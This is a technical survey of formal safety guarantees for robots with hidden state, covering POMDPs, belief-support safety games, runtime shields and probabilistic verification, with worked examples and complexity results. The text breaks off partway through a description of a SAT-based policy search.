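# Formal safety guarantees for robots that cannot observe their full state: game models, shields and probabilistic verification

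## What does a formal guarantee say about a robot that cannot see its full state?

A formal safety guarantee for a robot is a mathematical proof that a model of the robot and its surroundings meets a written requirement, for example that the robot never hits a wall. The model lists the situations that can arise, the actions the robot can take and their possible consequences. The requirement, or specification, defines which sequences of events are acceptable. The proof covers every sequence the model allows, including those that nobody has tested.

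Many robots cannot observe their full state, which is everything in the model that determines what can happen next. A warehouse robot with an accurate map may still be unable to tell which of two identical aisles it is in. A van may hide a pedestrian from a camera, and a position fix may arrive half a second late. The robot receives only an observation, which consists of its sensor readings, and different states may give the same observation. A proof about such a robot has to cover every state the robot might be in, or weight those states by their probability.

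### The conditional form

Guarantees of this kind are implications. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the implication out for machines under computer control. In words it is:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

Software can settle the first condition. A model checker, for instance, automatically examines all behaviours of a model. No such program can settle the second condition from the model alone, because the assumptions connect the model to a physical machine in a particular place. If an assumption fails, the proof still holds for the model but gives no reason to trust the machine.

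*Planning to Stop* (2026) presents a robot planner whose guarantees depend on six such assumptions. One is that the robot's real tracking errors, delays and braking stay within stated limits. Another is that the robot's evidence about the world covers all the space that obstacles occupy, for as long as the plan relies on that evidence. If a laser scanner misses a glass door, this assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies, even though the proof is still valid.

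A plan can also satisfy a specification that misstates what the user asked for, as Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*. If several books in a room fit the words "red book", a robot may follow its formal instructions exactly and still fetch the wrong one.

Research papers often leave their assumptions about sensors unstated. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published from 2014 to 2024. Sensing and perception accounted for 8.5% of the labels they assigned, and modelling for 53.8%. The sensing figure is low partly because some assumptions about perception are included in broader assumptions about the model. But the survey also found few explicit perception assumptions behind safety guarantees, where one would expect many. One paper in the survey does state such an assumption. Its safety proof holds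 only if at most *k* measurements are missing in every window of *m*, a condition that an engineer can test on the real sensor.

### States, observations and policies

The standard model of a robot that sees its state is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) for each state s, action a and next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a wheel on a slippery floor is more likely to slip after it has slipped once, the state has to include the recent slip.

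A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the robot receives only observations of the state. It adds a set of observations and a sensor model O(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. Many papers use a simpler version in which each state has one fixed observation. This version is just as general. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) note in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that a polynomial reduction turns a POMDP with random observations into one of the simpler kind. The reduction adds states that record the sensor reading.

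A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history of observations and actions. The rule may pick at random, but it must give each action the same probability after any two runs with the same history, even if the hidden states differ. The usual term for a policy in papers on games is "strategy".

Memory matters much more when a robot cannot see its full state than it does in an MDP. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the example of a robot on a grid of six locations that must reach a goal without entering a hazard. If the robot sees its location, it can choose the best action from that alone. But suppose two of the locations look the same, and the robot needs to go east in one and south in the other. A policy that always responds to the same observation with the same action cannot succeed. A policy with memory can go east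 twice, which makes it more likely that the robot has reached the second location, and then turn south.

### Specifications, and how firmly a policy meets them

An avoid specification requires that the robot never reach a bad state. A robot can often satisfy it by staying on its charging dock. A reach-avoid specification therefore requires the robot to reach a goal without entering a bad state on the way.

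A policy can meet a specification with a stated probability. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, describe a robot that moves on a grid of four columns and three rows and senses only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The bad states are certain cells and anywhere off the grid. The robot starts in the left-hand column and can move right three times. If all three moves succeed, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729, it can then move up and down safely for ever. This policy therefore avoids the bad states for ever with probability at least 0.729, provided that the success probability of 0.9 is correct and the moves fail independently.

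Stronger guarantees leave no such margin. A policy meets a specification *surely* if every possible run satisfies it, and *almost surely* if the probability of satisfying it is one. Suppose a robot must cross a door sill and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. The probability of n failures in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so a robot that keeps trying will cross almost surely, but not surely, because the model still contains a run on which every attempt fails. An opponent who could decide the outcome of each attempt would choose that run.

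For an avoid specification in a finite POMDP, the two notions are equivalent. A run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, and the product of those probabilities is positive. So if the probability of reaching a bad state is zero, no possible run reaches one.

*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) defines a limit-sure guarantee, which lies between almost-sure and merely probable success. It means that for every margin ε above zero, some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, though there may be no single policy that succeeds with probability one. The distinction hardly matters to someone buying a robot, but it matters for verification because algorithms can solve some of these problems and not others.

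### Tracking the hidden state

A history grows with every step, so a policy needs a summary of it. The usual summary is the belief, the probability distribution over states given the history so far. Kaelbling et al. (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, explain why this summary suffices: once the robot has the correct belief, no further detail of its past actions or observations adds information about the present state. Let b be the belief before an action a, and let o be the observation that follows. The new belief b′ comes from Bayes' rule:

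b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts the robot's next state by adding up the probability of arriving in s′ from every state s in which the robot might have been. Multiplying this prediction by O, the probability that the sensors would report o in state s′, reduces the weight of states that fit the observation badly. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to one.

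Kaelbling et al. illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. The robot recognises cell 3, the goal, without error, but cells 1, 2 and 4 look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west. A move into the wall at either end leaves it in place. The robot is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
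|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the move | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Belief after not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The robot can be in cell 1 after the move only if the move failed, starting from cell 1 (where the wall stopped it) or from cell 2. Each case has probability 0.333 × 0.1, and together they give 0.067. The observation then rules out cell 3. The other cells have a total probability of 0.667, so the probability of cell 1 becomes 0.067 / 0.667 = 0.100. If the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities for cells 1 to 4 are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so it is probably at the eastern end.

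Some guarantees need less than this. The belief support is the set of states that the history has not ruled out, without their probabilities. If B is the support before the action, the new support is:

B′ = { s′ : O(o | s′, a) > 0, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B }

The new support contains every state that the action can lead to from some state in B and in which the sensors could have reported o. The calculation uses only the graph of possible transitions and the observations possible in each state. In the corridor, the support starts as {1, 2, 4}. A move east can lead to any of the four cells, and not seeing the goal rules out cell 3, so the support is {1, 2, 4} again. It stays the same after the second move, even though the belief has shifted strongly towards cell 4.

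This loss of detail does not matter for almost-sure reach-avoid specifications. Junges and colleagues use the fact that if some policy succeeds almost surely from one belief, then some policy does so from every belief with the same support. A POMDP with finitely many states has infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many supports, so an algorithm can in principle examine every support, although their number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

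Working with supports also changes which modelling errors are dangerous. Changing the probability 0.9 to 0.6 or 0.999 would give the same supports, but omitting a possible transition can invalidate a proof. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot had assumed that moves never fail. The support would shrink from {1, 2, 4} to {2, 4} after one move and to {4} after two. A proof could then treat the robot's position as certain, although under the original model the robot is somewhere else with probability 0.264. A guarantee based on supports holds even if the probabilities are wrong, as long as the model includes everything that can happen. A guarantee that states a probability such as 0.729 also requires the probabilities in the model to be correct, or at least within known bounds.

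### Three families of methods

Three families of methods produce guarantees for these robots. They differ in what they assume about the environment, when they run and what they return.

Game models treat the environment as an opponent that chooses what happens after each of the robot's actions, within the limits set by the model. The designer solves the game before the robot starts work to find a policy that meets the specification whatever the opponent does. The solution often includes the winning region, the set of states, beliefs or belief supports from which such a policy exists. Treating the environment as an opponent is cautious. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, describes a drone next to a building in a gusty wind. From one grid cell the drone can fly north or east, and in both cases the wind could drive it into the building. If the wind is an opponent,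 the designer must count that cell as already lost, however rare such gusts are. Hidden state makes these games harder to solve because the robot must act without knowing the exact state of the game.

While the robot operates, a shield returns a set of allowed actions at each step and blocks or replaces any other action that the robot's controller proposes. The controller is often a policy learned by trial and error, with no guarantee of its own. When the state is hidden, the shield has to use a summary of the history. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), an estimator updates the belief support at every step, and the shield assigns a set of safe actions to each support. A shield's assumptions about the environment depend on the model used to build it, which may include an opponent or probabilities.

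Probabilistic verification starts from known probabilities, or from a set of probabilities that contains the true ones. It normally runs at design time and returns a number, such as the highest probability with which any policy can reach the goal without entering a hazard. For the drone beside the building, it would give the risk of a crash, whereas the game only marks the cell as lost. The same techniques can check that every policy stays within a limit, or produce a policy that does. When state is hidden, the result is usually a lower and an upper bound, because no algorithm can decide every such question exactly. Checking a given policy is far easier than finding one. As Chakraborty and colleagues explain, a policy with finite memory turns the POMDP into a random process with no choices left, and a model checker can analyse that process in time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and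 the policy.

These tools overlap, and a single robot may use all of them. Designers compute a shield by solving a game if they want protection against every behaviour of the environment, or by probabilistic model checking if they accept a small risk. Games and verification also overlap. A robust POMDP, whose probabilities are known only to lie in a given set, can be treated as a game in which an opponent picks the probabilities at each step. Latha and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of such sets, solving robust POMDPs and solving partially observable stochastic games reduce to each other in polynomial time. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) combines these ideas in a single shield. The method starts from a shield designed for a robot with perfect perception and computes a set that contains every belief compatible with the history and with intervals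 for the unknown probabilities. The set is a conservative approximation, so it may also contain other beliefs. The resulting shield allows an action only if, under every belief in the set, the original shield would have allowed that action with at least a chosen probability.

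## What can a robot guarantee against an opponent it cannot fully observe?

A safety game models an avoid specification, so the robot loses if play ever reaches a bad state. A designer can turn an MDP into a safety game by deleting the probabilities and letting the environment choose among the possible outcomes. These games are easy to solve when the robot sees the state, and the method for hidden state builds on that solution.

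### The game with nothing hidden

The algorithm works backwards from the bad states. It collects the dangerous states, from which the environment can force the robot into a bad state whatever the robot does:

D₀ = the bad states

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ, plus every state in which each of the robot's actions has a possible outcome in Dᵢ

In the delivery-drone example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the first pass adds the cells beside the building where the wind can turn any move into a crash. Later passes add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two moves, then three. The computation stops when a pass adds nothing, and the remaining states form the winning region. In each of these states, the robot has at least one action whose outcomes all stay inside the region, so a robot that always picks such an action surely avoids the bad states.

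The running time grows only linearly with the size of the game graph, because a program can handle each transition just once. For each state, it keeps a count of the actions that still look safe. When a state becomes dangerous, the program traces the transitions into it backwards and rules out the actions they belong to. A state whose count falls to zero also becomes dangerous.

### A game played on belief supports

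Suppose a robot stands in one of two aisles that look identical and has to turn left or right. Aisle A has an open pit on the left, and aisle B has one on the right. Both states are safe in the fully observed game, because each has one safe turn. But a robot that cannot tell the aisles apart has no turn that is safe in both, so checking each state separately is not enough to guarantee its safety.

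The standard remedy is to replace the game with another whose positions are belief supports. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, trace this subset construction to work by John Reif in 1979. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, generalised it from avoid specifications to any specification that refers only to observations and actions. (Papers on games often call the support the player's "knowledge", or simply its "belief".) A round of the new game goes as follows:

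1. The current position is a support B, and the robot picks an action a.
2. The opponent picks an observation o that some state in B could produce after a.
3. The next position is B′, the support updated with a and o.
4. If B′ contains a bad state, the robot has lost.

The robot can always compute its own support, so it knows the full position in this game, and the backward algorithm applies as before. In the warehouse, the algorithm marks the support {A, B} as dangerous, although {A} and {B} are both safe. If the robot had a scanner that gave different readings in the two aisles, {A, B} would be safe, because a scan would lead to {A} or {B}. The construction therefore finds policies in which the robot gathers information before it commits to a course of action.

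A policy that wins the new game also wins the real one because the true state is always in the support. If the support never contains a bad state, the robot is never in one. The converse holds because every state in the support can be reached by a run that fits the robot's history. If the support contains a bad state, the opponent could have steered the real game into it while the robot received the same observations, so the policy does not win surely.

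A safety guarantee can be wrong if the game model lets the robot, rather than its opponent, choose the observation. In Reif's formulation, a player directly chooses the visible result of its move. This is sound only under an axiom that positions which look alike must offer moves with the same visible results. *On Reif's algorithm for games of incomplete information* (2015) gives a game that breaks this axiom. Reif's algorithm gives the system as the winner because the system can pick a result that is available in only one of the two positions it might be in, but the environment wins by moving to the other position. A designer could make the same mistake by modelling a robot as able to choose whether it observes a clear corridor.

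### The price of hidden state

A game with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, but not all of them can arise as supports. Chatterjee and colleagues show that every reachable support lies within a single observation, so the number of supports depends more on how many states share an observation than on the total number of states. If 100 states fall into 20 observations of five states each, there are at most 20 × 31 = 620 supports. If they fall into two observations of 50, the limit is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵.

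An algorithm can also avoid listing every support. A policy that wins from a set of states also wins from each of its subsets, since the robot then has fewer possibilities to handle. The algorithm therefore needs to store only the largest winning sets. For example, storing {1, 2, 3} covers all seven of its non-empty subsets. Chatterjee and colleagues compute directly with collections of these largest sets, which they call antichains. This often saves work, but the worst case remains exponential.

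No algorithm can avoid that worst case. Deciding whether a player can reach a goal takes polynomial time with full observation, but with hidden state the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be solved in exponential time and is as hard as any problem that can. Some instances therefore require exponential time. These results measure the size of a game by its explicit list of states. Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, studied games described by a short program, for which the time is doubly exponential in the length of the description. The two results are consistent because a short program can describe exponentially many states (30 yes-or-no variables give about a billion), and the subset construction adds a second exponential.

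### When the robot has to toss a coin

When both players fully observe the state in these turn-based games, one player always has a strategy that is sure to win, and neither needs memory or randomness to reach a goal or avoid a bad state. When some of the state is hidden, players may need both memory and randomness, and in some games neither player has a strategy that is sure to win.

In a scenario adapted from a small example by Chatterjee and colleagues, a robot faces two doors that look alike, one of which a person has secretly bolted. If the robot tries the bolted door, it has to go back and start again, and the person chooses again which door to bolt. A person who knows the robot's deterministic policy can predict which door it will try next and bolt that door every time, so no policy reaches the other side surely. But the person cannot be sure of keeping the robot out either, because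 for every sequence of bolted doors, some sequence of attempts gets through.

A robot that tosses a coin to choose a door before each attempt eventually gets through almost surely, because each attempt succeeds with probability one half whichever door the person bolts. This holds only if the person cannot predict the coin. If the person knew the seed of the robot's random number generator, they could predict its choices as if it were deterministic.

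Randomising actions helps only in reaching a goal. As in a POMDP, a policy that meets an avoid specification almost surely also meets it surely, so the designer can fix any one of the actions the policy might draw at each step without losing safety. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) note in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* that deterministic policies do as well as randomised ones in a POMDP, which has no opponent, so hidden state alone does not make randomness necessary.

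### Chance moves and an opponent with a limited view

In a partially observable stochastic game, the two players' choices determine a probability distribution over next states, and at least one player does not see the full state. For a robot, the game is one-sided if only the robot's view is limited and two-sided if the opponent's view is limited too. A designer who does not know what the opponent can see may assume that it sees everything, because a policy that wins against an all-seeing opponent also wins against a less informed one.

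In games with chance moves, a robot's belief support may not be enough to choose its next action. Chatterjee and Doyen give an example with a robot that sees nothing until it reaches the goal. The opponent secretly picks one of two starting states, and the robot's support remains that pair until it reaches the goal. If the robot plays action a whenever it has this support, the opponent can start the game in the second state and the robot never reaches the goal. If the robot alternates between a and b, it reaches the goal almost surely. The support still determines whether the robot can win, but a deterministic policy must also take into account what the robot has just tried.

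Their solution adds a second set to the support. It contains the states that still "owe" the robot a chance of reaching the goal:

- When the owing set is empty, the algorithm refills it with the whole support.
- For each state in the set, the robot's next action must give a positive probability of progress, whatever the opponent does.
- A state leaves the set when the goal is reached along the chosen branch.

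If the owing set becomes empty infinitely often, the robot gets infinitely many chances to reach the goal, each with at least some fixed probability of success, so it reaches the goal almost surely. Each of the n states is outside the support, in the support only, or in both the support and the owing set, so there are at most 3ⁿ positions, compared with 2ⁿ in the plain construction. The problem remains EXPTIME-complete.

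A robot that can randomise and remembers which actions it took needs only belief supports, not the second set. Belief supports are not enough if the random draw happens outside the robot's controller and the controller never learns the result. Chatterjee and Doyen found that earlier papers had overlooked this distinction, and that one had published an exponential memory bound for two-sided games that was far too low. The true requirement is non-elementary, meaning that it exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials 2^(2^(2^…)) as the game grows. Deterministic policies need as much memory even when the robot sees everything and only the opponent is partly blind. The extra information lets the robot win from more states, but the policies that use it can be enormous.

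Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, analysed games in which both players have partial observation and each remembers its own actions. One player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent this. They proved that, for any starting distribution, exactly one of three things holds: the first player can win almost surely, the second can win surely, or each can secure a positive probability of winning.

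For a robot with an avoid specification, the bad states are the target and the robot is the player trying to avoid them. Bertrand and colleagues start with all supports that contain no bad state, then repeatedly discard any support from which every action might lead outside the remaining set. From the supports that are left, the robot has a strategy that surely avoids the bad states. From any other support, an opponent that acts at random, without observing anything, reaches a bad state with positive probability. A designer who wants a sure guarantee therefore gains nothing by modelling what the opponent cannot see.

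A robot trying to reach a goal can benefit from the opponent's ignorance, but that ignorance also makes the computation harder. The opponent may have to guess what the robot believes, in which case its policy tracks pairs, each consisting of a state and a set of states the robot might consider possible. There are exponentially many such pairs, and reasoning about sets of them makes the running time doubly exponential.

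### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Some of these problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every game. Latha and colleagues list the known results for one-sided games and transfer them to robust POMDPs.

| Specification | Surely | Almost surely | Limit-surely | With probability at least p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reach a bad state | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
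| Reach a goal | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Visit a goal again and again for ever | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Visit bad states only finitely often | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A reach-avoid specification belongs in the second row, because the designer can turn each bad state into a trap from which the robot never reaches the goal. The last column is undecidable even without an opponent. A numerical threshold depends on the exact belief, not only on its support. For two-sided games, almost-sure reaching is decidable in doubly exponential time if the players remember their own actions. If they do not, it was still an open problem in 2026 whether any algorithm can decide it, according to Latha and colleagues.

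The undecidability here comes largely from allowing policies unlimited memory, which no robot has. For a robot, it is arguably better to ask whether some policy with finite memory wins a one-sided game almost surely. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2014) studied this question in *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies*, for a class of specifications that covers every row of the table. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, and exponential memory is enough.

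Guarantees are harder to obtain for teams than for single robots. Reif and Peterson report that a game with three players can be undecidable even when its positions fit into a fixed amount of memory. Such games become decidable if the members of a team can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees, although each extra level can add another exponential to the running time. Two robots that each see something the other misses cannot be ranked this way. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the team's policies to a bounded number of memory states, and allows every transition probability to be wrong by up to a margin ε. If the team's policies are deterministic, the problem is in a complexity class just above NP, which is usually ranked well below exponential time.

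Practical solvers for one-sided games mostly optimize expected reward. According to *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), they adapt value iteration for POMDPs, which repeatedly improves an estimate of the reward obtainable from each belief, either exactly or only at selected beliefs. With discounting, rewards far in the future count for little, so a finite calculation can come close to the true value. However, a strategy with a high discounted reward may still let the robot reach a bad state.

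### Safety against an opponent, reward against chance

In *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2021), Carr, Jansen and colleagues sought a robot that never reaches a bad state, whatever its opponent does, and that earns as much expected reward as possible. This problem is undecidable in general. They made it tractable by assuming that the reward depends only on state features the opponent cannot influence, and that safety depends only on state features the robot observes exactly.

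The method first drops everything irrelevant to safety, which leaves a fully observed game. An optimisation program then computes a permissive policy for this game, listing several safe actions for each state where possible. Shields use the same kind of policy. The method then removes the opponent and all actions not in the permissive policy, and solves the remaining POMDP with an ordinary solver. Any policy the solver returns is safe because only safe actions remain.

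Carr and colleagues tried this on three problems. In one, a delivery drone does not know where it is in a city, but must keep a balloon in sight without ever hitting it. In another, a small robot modelled on NASA's Mars helicopter looks for valuable rocks with a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Its battery lasts five steps, and every five steps an opponent decides which of two charging points works. In the third, a car that sees only the traffic lights ahead drives near a pedestrian who ignores the lights.

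| Problem | States in the game | Time for the game | States in the POMDP | Time for the POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, grid size 15, window size 5 | 24 | 0.23 s | 37,065 | 823 s |
| Drone, grid size 40, window size 7 | 48 | 0.81 s | 663,229 | 25,301 s |
| Charging robot | 84 | 0.12 s | 56 | 1.3 s |
| Car, grid size 3, pedestrian must not follow it | 1,048 | 5.3 s | 26,244 | 350 s |

The safety game is tiny in every case. For the drone, its states are only positions relative to the balloon, so it does not grow with the city. There are 24 of them, one for each cell in a five-by-five window except the cell where the two collide. The POMDP takes nearly all the computation time and affects only the reward.

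For comparison, Carr and colleagues replaced the opponent with one that acts at random and solved the whole model as a single POMDP. On the grid of size 15, this took 6,943 seconds, more than eight times as long as the split method, and provided no safety guarantee. On a grid of size 25, it exceeded the 100,000-second limit, while the split method took 3,078 seconds.

The charging policy also ran on a real wheeled robot, with simulated readings from the rocks. The permissive policy ruled out the trip to one distant rock, because three moves there and three back would have drained the battery.

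These guarantees apply to robots with hidden state, but the safety proofs do not depend on the hidden part. The charging robot knows its battery level and which charging point works, but not which rocks are worth sampling. The car's guarantee assumes that its laser scanner reports the pedestrian's exact position. A pedestrian behind a parked van violates that assumption, and the designer must then return to belief supports and the exponential computation they require.

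### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that treating rare and common events alike may be overly conservative, and that assuming sensors always fail would leave no useful behaviour. Caution also reduces performance. In one of the article's experiments, wind had a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course in each cell. A drone that was allowed no risk flew the long way round a building and earned less reward than drones that were allowed a little risk.

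A game model does not need probabilities, which helps when a designer has no data to estimate them from. For example, nobody has reliable figures for how a stranger's drone will behave in an unfamiliar city. If the model treats that drone as an opponent, the guarantee holds for every behaviour the model allows it, including deliberate pursuit.

The result on random opponents by Bertrand and colleagues also shows that the game is conservative because it demands zero risk. If the robot cannot surely avoid the bad states, an environment that acts at random will reach one with positive probability. Replacing the malicious wind with a random one would therefore not enlarge the winning region, provided every gust stays possible. A designer who accepts some risk needs probabilities, or at least bounds on them.

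A model can also weaken the opponent without using probabilities, by limiting how often it can take its most harmful actions. For example, the model might allow at most one gust in any three consecutive moves. The state then has to record how recently the last gust came, which triples the number of states. If the robot cannot detect gusts, this record is also hidden and enlarges the belief supports. But cells that the wind could otherwise make fatal may become safe to enter. The guarantee no longer holds if a second gust comes sooner than the limit allows.

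## How does a shield choose safe actions when the state is hidden?

Solving a safety game produces a safe policy, but that policy rarely does the robot's job well. A shield uses the solved game only to determine which actions are safe, and another controller chooses among them.

Shields come from chip design, where Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed them in *Shield Synthesis* to protect hardware too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may use many sensors to keep traffic flowing, but only three of its rules are critical. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have a phase of red before green passes from one road to the other. A program solves a safety game based on these rules alone and produces a small circuit,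 the shield, which changes the controller's output only when that output would break a rule.

Even this first shield had to handle uncertainty. If the controller gives both roads a green light, the shield cannot determine which correct output the controller should have given. It therefore uses a form of the subset construction to track every possibility until later outputs rule some of them out.

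*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. Without a shield, the program learns that an action is dangerous by taking it. In one example, a 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 94 litres, the tank may reach 94 + 3 × 2 = 100 litres before the valve can close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. If the valve closes at 3 litres, the tank may be empty three seconds later, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. The shield needs no information about the program's task, which is to save heating energy.

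### Before or after the choice

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses. A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the controller proposes and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one. Both kinds use the same winning region and give the same protection.

A post-posed shield works with a finished controller that has no information about the shield. During training, however, the shield may replace the learner's proposed action, and the learner still needs a reward to record for its proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two solutions. The learner can record a penalty, which discourages the proposal, or the reward that the replacement earned, which makes the unsafe proposal equivalent to the safe action for the learner. Neither solution guarantees that the final policy is safe by itself, so the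 shield has to stay on after training. A preemptive shield avoids the problem because the robot carries out every action the learner picks. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports experiments in which agents with a preemptive shield outperformed agents with a post-posed one.

Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the history so far, a violation could follow that action whatever the learner did next. But the construction assumes the shield can observe the safety-relevant part of the state, such as the water level. If the robot cannot observe that part, the shield must rely on the history instead.

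### A shield on belief supports

Junges and colleagues constructed such a shield for reach-avoid specifications in POMDPs. It has three parts:

1. The *belief-support MDP* is a model whose states are belief supports. An action leads from a support B to one new support for each observation that can follow. A support counts as bad if it contains any bad state, and as a goal only if all its states are goals.
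2. The winning region W contains supports from which some policy almost surely reaches a goal support without passing through a bad one.
3. While the robot runs, an estimator updates the support after every step, and the shield looks up which actions are safe.

The shield's rule for a support B in W is:

allowed(B) = { a : B′ is in W for every observation o that can follow a }

Here B′ is the support B updated with action a and observation o. The shield blocks a if any possible observation would put B′ outside W.

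A small maze that Junges and colleagues use to explain their algorithm also illustrates the rule. A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, runs from west to east. Passages lead south from cells 1, 3 and 5, through cells 6, 7 and 8, to cells 9, 10 and 11. Cell 10 is the goal, and cells 9 and 11 are bad. The robot senses only which neighbouring cells are open, so cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same. If every move succeeds, the shield gives these answers:

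| Belief support | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| {6, 7, 8} | North | South, which could lead to cell 9 or 11 |
| {6} | North | South, which leads to cell 9 |
| {7} | North and south | Nothing |
| {1} | East and south | Nothing |

Suppose the robot starts in cell 6, 7 or 8 and does not know which. It has to go north. There it finds a corner that opens to the east, so it must be in cell 1. It then moves two cells east and one south, to cell 7. Its sensor readings are now the same as in the cell where it started, but the support (the set of cells it could be in) is {7}, so the shield allows it to go south to the goal. A shield that used only the current observation would have to block south in all three cells, and the robot could never reach the goal.

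The last row shows how permissive the shield is. The shield lets the robot go south from cell 1 into the wrong passage because the robot can still turn back at cell 6.

### Why the probabilities drop out

Let f(s) be the probability that a given policy fails if the robot is really in state s. If the robot's belief is b, the overall probability of failure is a weighted average:

Pr(failure) = Σₛ b(s) · f(s)

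No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if f(s) = 0 for every state s in the support, meaning every state with b(s) > 0. The sizes of the weights don't matter, so a policy that wins almost surely from one belief also does so from every belief with the same support.

For a related reason, the shield does not need the exact transition probabilities. Whether the robot can ever reach a bad state depends only on which transitions are possible. For the goal, suppose that in every situation the robot can get into, the policy gives it some route to the goal of at most n steps, each with probability at least p. The robot then reaches the goal within n steps with probability at least pⁿ. The chance that it has still not arrived after k rounds of n steps is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. With n = 5, the chance of arriving in each round is at least 0.59 if p is 0.9, but may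 be as low as 0.00001 if p is 0.1. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.1 can therefore raise the expected wait from about two rounds to 100,000, but the robot still arrives almost surely.

A designer therefore does not need to estimate probabilities for this shield. However, the shield is as cautious as one based on a game, so a sensor error that happens once in a million readings restricts the robot as much as one that happens every minute. In a 2026 test with perception errors, a shield of this kind blocked almost every action. Shields that allow a small probability of failure are an alternative.

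### When the shield is the solution of a game

For an avoid specification, solving the safety game on belief supports gives the support-based shield. The backward algorithm keeps a support if at least one action passes the shield's test. The POMDP and the game have the same winning region because chance in the POMDP can produce the same observations as the opponent in the game.

A shield built from the full winning region is also the most permissive safe policy. It blocks only actions that might lead outside the region, and no safe policy can use those actions because no policy can guarantee safety from there. Every other action leaves a safe continuation, so the shield allows it.

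Reaching a goal is different, because an opponent can forever prevent an outcome that chance would eventually produce. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) point out in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* that contingent planning, a related method, treats chance as an opponent and so solves a different problem. Junges and colleagues note that reaching a goal with probability 1 also corresponds to a game, but one with special rules.

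Unlike an avoid shield, a reach-avoid shield also depends on how the controller chooses among the allowed actions. In the maze, a robot could move back and forth between cells 1 and 6 forever without violating the shield. Junges and colleagues therefore impose two conditions. The region must be *productive*, which means that from every support in it, some path inside the region leads to the goal. The policy must be *fair*, which means that if it meets a support infinitely often, it takes every allowed action there infinitely often. Under these conditions the robot reaches the goal almost surely. A learner that keeps exploring all allowed actions at random is fair. A trained controller that always picks its highest-ranked action may not be, and then only the avoid part of the guarantee is certain.

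### Finding the region without listing the supports

One benchmark that Junges and colleagues use is a robot that collects rocks on a six-by-six grid. The problem has 816 states and about 7.7 × 10²⁵ belief supports, too many to list. The policies that solve such problems are often simple, so their algorithm searches for policies instead.

It builds on the work of Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, who looked for memoryless policies, which react only to the current observation. Deciding whether a memoryless policy can win is NP-complete, whereas the general problem is EXPTIME-complete. NP-complete problems suit a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The variables in this formula stand for three kinds of statement:

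- The policy may take action a after observation z.
- The robot can get into state s under this policy.
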